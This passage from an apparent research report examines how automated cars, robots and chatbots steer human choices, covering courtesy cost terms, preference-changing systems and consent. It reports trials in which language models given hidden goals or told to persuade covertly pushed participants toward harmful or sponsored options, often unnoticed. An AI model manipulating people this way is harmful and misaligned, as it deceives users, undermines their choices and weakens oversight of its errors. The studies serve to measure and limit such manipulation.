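Drivers may also resist Lazar and colleagues' scheme more than they did the experiment on Interstate 24, where those behind the RAV4 got a smoother journey by doing what they would have done anyway. Under the scheme, a driver has to leave their lane because an automated car deliberately slowed them down, and most of the benefit goes to other people. If the driver doesn't move, the car has slowed the lane without any benefit. Drivers who meet such cars every day might also learn to wait them out, as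 people in simulators learned to get past cars that were designed to slow them down.

### What robotaxis can and cannot tell us

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, share the road with people who are not taking part in an experiment, so they could provide much better evidence than a simulator about how people respond to automated cars over months or years.

The only evidence about automated cars in these studies is an anecdote. One of Yang and colleagues' participants said the creeping car reminded them of meeting Waymo robotaxis at hilly intersections in San Francisco. Both cars would stop for up to 30 seconds, and then the participant would usually go first. This resembles the needless delay in the merge table, but one person's memory can't show how common such delays are, or whether the same driver would have waited less for a human.

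A company's statement that its cars have become more assertive would describe a change in the software, not how other drivers respond to it. Those drivers might yield, refuse to yield or not notice.

An automated car's crash rate doesn't measure how the car changes other people's driving. Two robotaxis could each crash once in a million miles even though drivers push in front of one, because they have learned that it waits for everybody, and let the other in, because it edges forward. A car's crash rate could also fall because it brakes faster, while everyone else drives as before.

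A researcher would measure influence by recording what other people do, such as how large a gap drivers need before turning in front of a robotaxi, how much room cyclists leave when passing, and how often pedestrians step out before the car has stopped. The researcher would then compare this behavior with how people respond to human-driven cars making the same approach at the same junction in similar traffic. An operator could go further by randomly choosing which cars first receive a more assertive version of the software.

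### Which effects have reached the road

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from outside a simulator |
|---|---|
| A car that slows briefly makes drivers more likely to turn in front of it | None in the Delft study |
| Drivers find an adaptive car less stressful at intersections | None in the virtual-reality study |
| A car can get a driver to slow down or let it in | A demonstration of BAIT on small electric vehicles, without a comparison planner |
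| One steady car smooths the traffic behind it | A closed track, then one analysed wave on a public highway |
| Automated cars can move human drivers into other lanes to increase capacity | None, and the test of the full scheme had no human drivers |

Damping waves is the only one of these effects with measured results from ordinary traffic. It was probably the easiest to move out of the laboratory, because it relies on something drivers already do and doesn't require them to work out what the car intends. The Interstate 24 trial lasted only five days, however. Commuters who met such cars every morning might learn to cut into the space in front of them, which the cars need to absorb the next wave.

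## Deciding which kinds of influence to allow

A planner that predicts how people will respond to it will use any response that raises its reward, even one that harms them. In the small speed example, the car gained 4 by making the driver 416 worse off.

Whether to allow this kind of influence depends on at least four things: who gains, whether the person's goals change or only their actions, whether they can see what the agent is doing and why, and whether they can refuse. The table applies these questions to cases from earlier in the report.

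| Influence | Who gains | What changes | Is it open? | Can the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot puts a plate next to a cook | Both, if they want the same meal | Actions | The plate is visible, but the reason isn't | Yes, by ignoring the plate |
| A car merges in front of a driver to slow them down | The car | Actions | The move is visible, but the purpose isn't | Not without risking a crash |
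| A drone varies how close it comes, to keep people unsure | The drone | Beliefs | No | Yes, by walking on |
| A robot arm pulls towards another tray until the person changes their mind | Both, if the robot is right | Goals | Partly | Yes, by pulling back |
| A robot insists on turning a table the better way | Both | Strategy | The person doesn't know the reason | No, because the task can't finish otherwise |

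A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. The robot that would only turn the table one way had picked the better way, but it left people no choice.

### Adding the other driver's loss to the car's cost

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, propose that a car should count the inconvenience it causes. Their planner predicts the driver's best response to each plan, as Sadigh and colleagues' does, but minimises

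car's own cost + λ_c × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and λ_c sets how much courtesy matters. The car receives a penalty for making the driver worse off than in some alternative situation, but no bonus for making them better off. Sun and colleagues base this on the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They also didn't want to penalize the car for the driver's whole cost, since some of it would have nothing to do with the car.

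The designer has to choose the alternative, and Sun and colleagues consider three. The robot car could be absent from the road, do whatever is best for the human driver, or carry on as it was. The choice matters in the merge table, where the human gets 1 if the robot merges and 3 if it waits. If the alternative is a robot that does what is best for the human, merging leaves the human 2 worse off. Merging is then worth 3 − 2λ_c to the robot and waiting is worth 1, so it merges only if λ_c is below 1. But if the robot has already started to merge and the alternative is that it carries on, the human would have got only 1 anyway, so the loss is zero and the robot merges no matter how high λ_c is.

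The same reversal appeared in the paper's simulations. A human driver wanted to turn right while an automated car approached from the left. The car braked and let the driver go first under either of the first two alternatives, but went first when the alternative was to keep going. This last alternative has another weakness, because the planner updates "as it was" at every step. A car could in principle edge over gradually and treat each small intrusion as normal.

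In simulated lane changes, a higher courtesy weight λ_c made the car leave a larger gap, so the driver behind braked less. When the driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them instead. In another scenario, when λ_c was high enough, the car backed up to block a third vehicle so that the driver could get past. The planner counted only that driver's inconvenience, so it did not avoid inconveniencing anyone else.

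Sun and colleagues tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive, using recordings of 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of the recordings, one with the courtesy term and one without, then used each to plan the other 53 lane changes. With the courtesy term, the planned paths were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This is a good reason to include the term when predicting how people merge, but it doesn't show that the drivers were being considerate, because they may have left a larger gap to avoid being hit from behind.

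The recordings can't determine how courteous a car should be, either. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the courtesy weight, λ_c, is hard to set, and that a weight learned from human drivers may not be the one we want. They suggest that a car with no passengers could be more courteous than people. The designer of an automated car chooses λ_c, whereas Schwarting and colleagues estimated their angle for each driver.

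### Whose preferences count

A courtesy term measures harm against the preferences a driver already has. An agent meant to help people improve may need to change their preferences, so it needs a different standard. Nofshin and colleagues use the person's own stated goal, such as rehabilitating a shoulder. Their agent earns reward when the person reaches the goal and loses some when the person quits or the agent has to intervene.

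Even this standard involves a judgement about what is good for the person. In the model, quitting has some value for them, and they may have good reasons to stop, but the agent always treats quitting as a failure. Nofshin and colleagues also assume that each intervention wears off by the next time step, so they don't address what to do when an agent permanently changes what someone values.

If an agent changes what people want and the change lasts, it can alter the standard by which they judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function. They define influence more narrowly than usual, as making a person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

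In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0 and the system acts three times.

| Preferences that count | Show Bob conspiracy theories | Do nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial ones | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
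| Bob's current ones at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show them |
| Bob's final ones | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Show them |

Using Bob's current preferences gives the system a reason to change them if it has enough time to benefit. Using his final preferences is worse in this respect, because his approval after the change outweighs his earlier objection even if the system acts only once.

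Following Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later lost interest. Following initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and remain one.

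Whether Bob's original preferences are the right standard depends on the details of the example. If Bob dreaded exercise and the system could get him to love it, most people would probably approve, even though the numbers could be the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to identify the right standard from the mathematics alone.

They also propose a cautious rule, which allows influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate the outcome at least as highly as the outcome of doing nothing. The rule would allow a tutor that all of a student's possible selves appreciate. In Bob's case, the system could only do nothing, because his two selves disagree. The paper compares eight standards, including this one, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence in some example or is too cautious to be practical. The analysis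 assumes that the system knows all the person's possible preferences and how they change, so learning more about people wouldn't remove the problem.

The cautious rule also needs a definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to define for a car in traffic because keeping its speed, braking and stopping all affect the drivers behind. A designer would have to choose a baseline, as with the courtesy term.

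### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

The most direct evidence that AI can steer people against their own interests comes from conversation rather than from robots or cars. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people. Each person considered three hypothetical situations, about either purchases (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional problems (such as a conflict with a friend). Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent for at least ten turns.

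All three agents used GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality. The neutral agent was instructed to help the participant. The second agent had a hidden goal that earned it 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants' top choice got better or worse.

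| Agent | Purchases: worse | Purchases: better | Emotional: worse | Emotional: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, with 35.8% getting worse for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden goal. The effect is large either way. Adding the tactics made almost no difference, so an instruction to pursue a harmful goal was enough to produce the effect. More than three quarters of participants in every group still described their agent as helpful.

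"Worse" includes switching from one harmful option to another, so not all of these people had given up a good choice. The participants also had nothing at stake and were responding to a request the researchers had written. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them, so the trial provides little evidence about people who may be especially vulnerable.

Two larger studies from 2026 used newer models. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book that they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To calculate the detection score in the table, the researchers took the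 share of the books each person named as promoted that really were promoted, then averaged it across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
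| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to chat made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade did. The five models did not differ significantly. Chatbots often praised the sponsored books, but people's choices depended more on how the chatbot treated the other books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot warned them about the alternatives or said very little about them. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, people who picked one didn't necessarily get a worse book. The experiment therefore shows a loss of control over the choice more clearly than harm.

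In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count an AI system's attempt to get around someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, whether or not the person ends up worse off. Their studies at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of one-sided cards. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while another had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive.

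In the policy conversations, the version told to manipulate used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. The model had the most effect on investment decisions and the least on health, where the version that wasn't told to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. A single test of how manipulative a model is would therefore miss much of this variation.

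These findings don't transfer directly to robots and cars. A chatbot mainly changes what people believe about their options, but a car can take an option away by moving into a gap. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from coercion, which restricts a person's choices by force, and from nudging, which rearranges them. In these terms, leaving a plate beside a cook is a nudge, and forcing a driver to brake is closer to coercion. The cook and the shopper can also take their time, while the driver has about a second to react. We can't use the 61% of people who accepted a chatbot's recommendation to estimate how many drivers would yield to a car.

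### The arguments over deliberate influence

The best argument for designing influence deliberately is that agents will influence people anyway. The self-play agents in the ring-shaped kitchen forced people to give way, although nobody had designed them to. Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving influence out of the model does more harm than good, because a system can still learn to exploit influence its designers ignored. They also point out that some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to change people.

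This is a convincing argument for modelling influence but a weaker one for rewarding it, because a planner can predict that a driver will brake and penalize the braking, as the courtesy term does. An agent that ignores its influence can't weigh the driver's braking against its own goals.

The first reason to limit an agent's influence is that its goal may be wrong. The robot arm, for example, could pull people towards the wrong tray. An agent that is good at changing people's minds also weakens an important check on its mistakes, because people who might have objected may come to agree with it.

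Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that even a system that does exactly what people intend can shape those intentions, because people are easier to satisfy when they want fewer and more predictable things. By agency they mean people's power to control their present and future goals. They argue that feeling in control isn't enough to protect agency, because people can feel that way when something else is causing their actions. They therefore want AI systems to treat preserving agency as a separate objective, not as something that follows from doing what people ask.

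They rely on arguments and simple simulations, and they are concerned with superhuman AI rather than self-driving cars. They expect that AI systems will increasingly have to judge what preserves human agency, so their proposal would, awkwardly, leave another important decision to machines. A simpler suggestion in the same paper is to set fixed limits on how far an AI system may shift people's values.

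Well-meant influence can have side effects when people learn from one another. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) simulated people who repeatedly played a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The simulated people tended to copy players who did well. A minority of artificial agents tried to make the population fairer by rewarding generous offers and high standards. Sometimes this worked, and sometimes everyone stayed selfish. In a third outcome, people dealt fairly with the artificial agents but refused every offer from one another. Once the researchers knew about this outcome, they could prevent it by changing which offers the artificial agents accepted.

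### Disclosure, limits and consent

Salvi and colleagues tested disclosure, the most obvious remedy. A warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The comparison is imprecise, with reported standard errors compatible with anything from a slight increase to a drop of about 12 points, and the researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one. Still, more than half of the people who received the warning chose a sponsored book. A label can tell people that a chatbot is promoting something without helping them notice how it plays down the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as separating recommendations from advertising or auditing the chatbot's instructions.

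Disclosure may work better when it explains a simple rule that people can act on, as the car's horn did at the one-lane bridge. But disclosure can also reduce an agent's influence, which gives the agent's owner a reason not to disclose. In Cimpeanu and Stewart's model, artificial agents sometimes did better by revealing that they were artificial, but in a second game, about exchanging favours, doing so usually made it harder for them to encourage cooperation.

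A limit on harm applies whether or not people notice the influence. A firm limit rules some plans out, whereas a large enough gain for the car can outweigh a courtesy term. If a robot in the merge table may leave the human at most 1 worse off than if it waited, it can't merge, because merging leaves the human 2 worse off. Choosing the limit is difficult. A limit of zero could leave a car stuck on the on-ramp in dense traffic, and a limit on each encounter doesn't protect a commuter who loses a little to each of 20 cars. The EU's AI Act sets a high threshold. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They warn that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

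An agent can also be more careful when it is unsure what someone wants. Suppose a robot is 70% sure that a cook would rather make the salad. Steering the cook toward the salad gains 5 points if the robot is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, for an expected value of −2.5. The robot should steer only if it is more than 80% sure, and otherwise leave the cook alone or ask. This rule protects people from confident mistakes only if the robot's probabilities are accurate. It also gives the robot a reason to make people more predictable, as SILI did with its partners. The rule doesn't determine which preferences should count when the robot's own actions will change them.

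Consent works best when a person chooses to use the agent and can stop. Someone who installs a physical therapy app has agreed to some pressure to exercise. But consent given in advance can conflict with what the person wants later. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then asks it to order fast food. The assistant can't respect both decisions. A designer could ask Alice at the start what the assistant should do if she changes her mind, and require a delay before she can cancel the rule. She would then at least have agreed to how the assistant handles the conflict.

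Another test is whether people stand by their choice once they know how the agent influenced it. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of the book, then repeated the offer after explaining the experiment. Between 30% and 39% kept the book the first time, and persuasion made no significant difference. After the explanation, the share fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, and by about 1 point in the search group. Most people who had kept the book therefore still wanted it, but some changed their minds.

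Other drivers can't read an automated car's terms or opt out of dealing with it, and they may not even know that it is automated. Traffic rules partly take the place of consent, because people know from them what to expect from one another. Such a rule supported what the car did at the one-lane bridge, but drivers have accepted no rule that entitles a car to slow down to push them into another lane.
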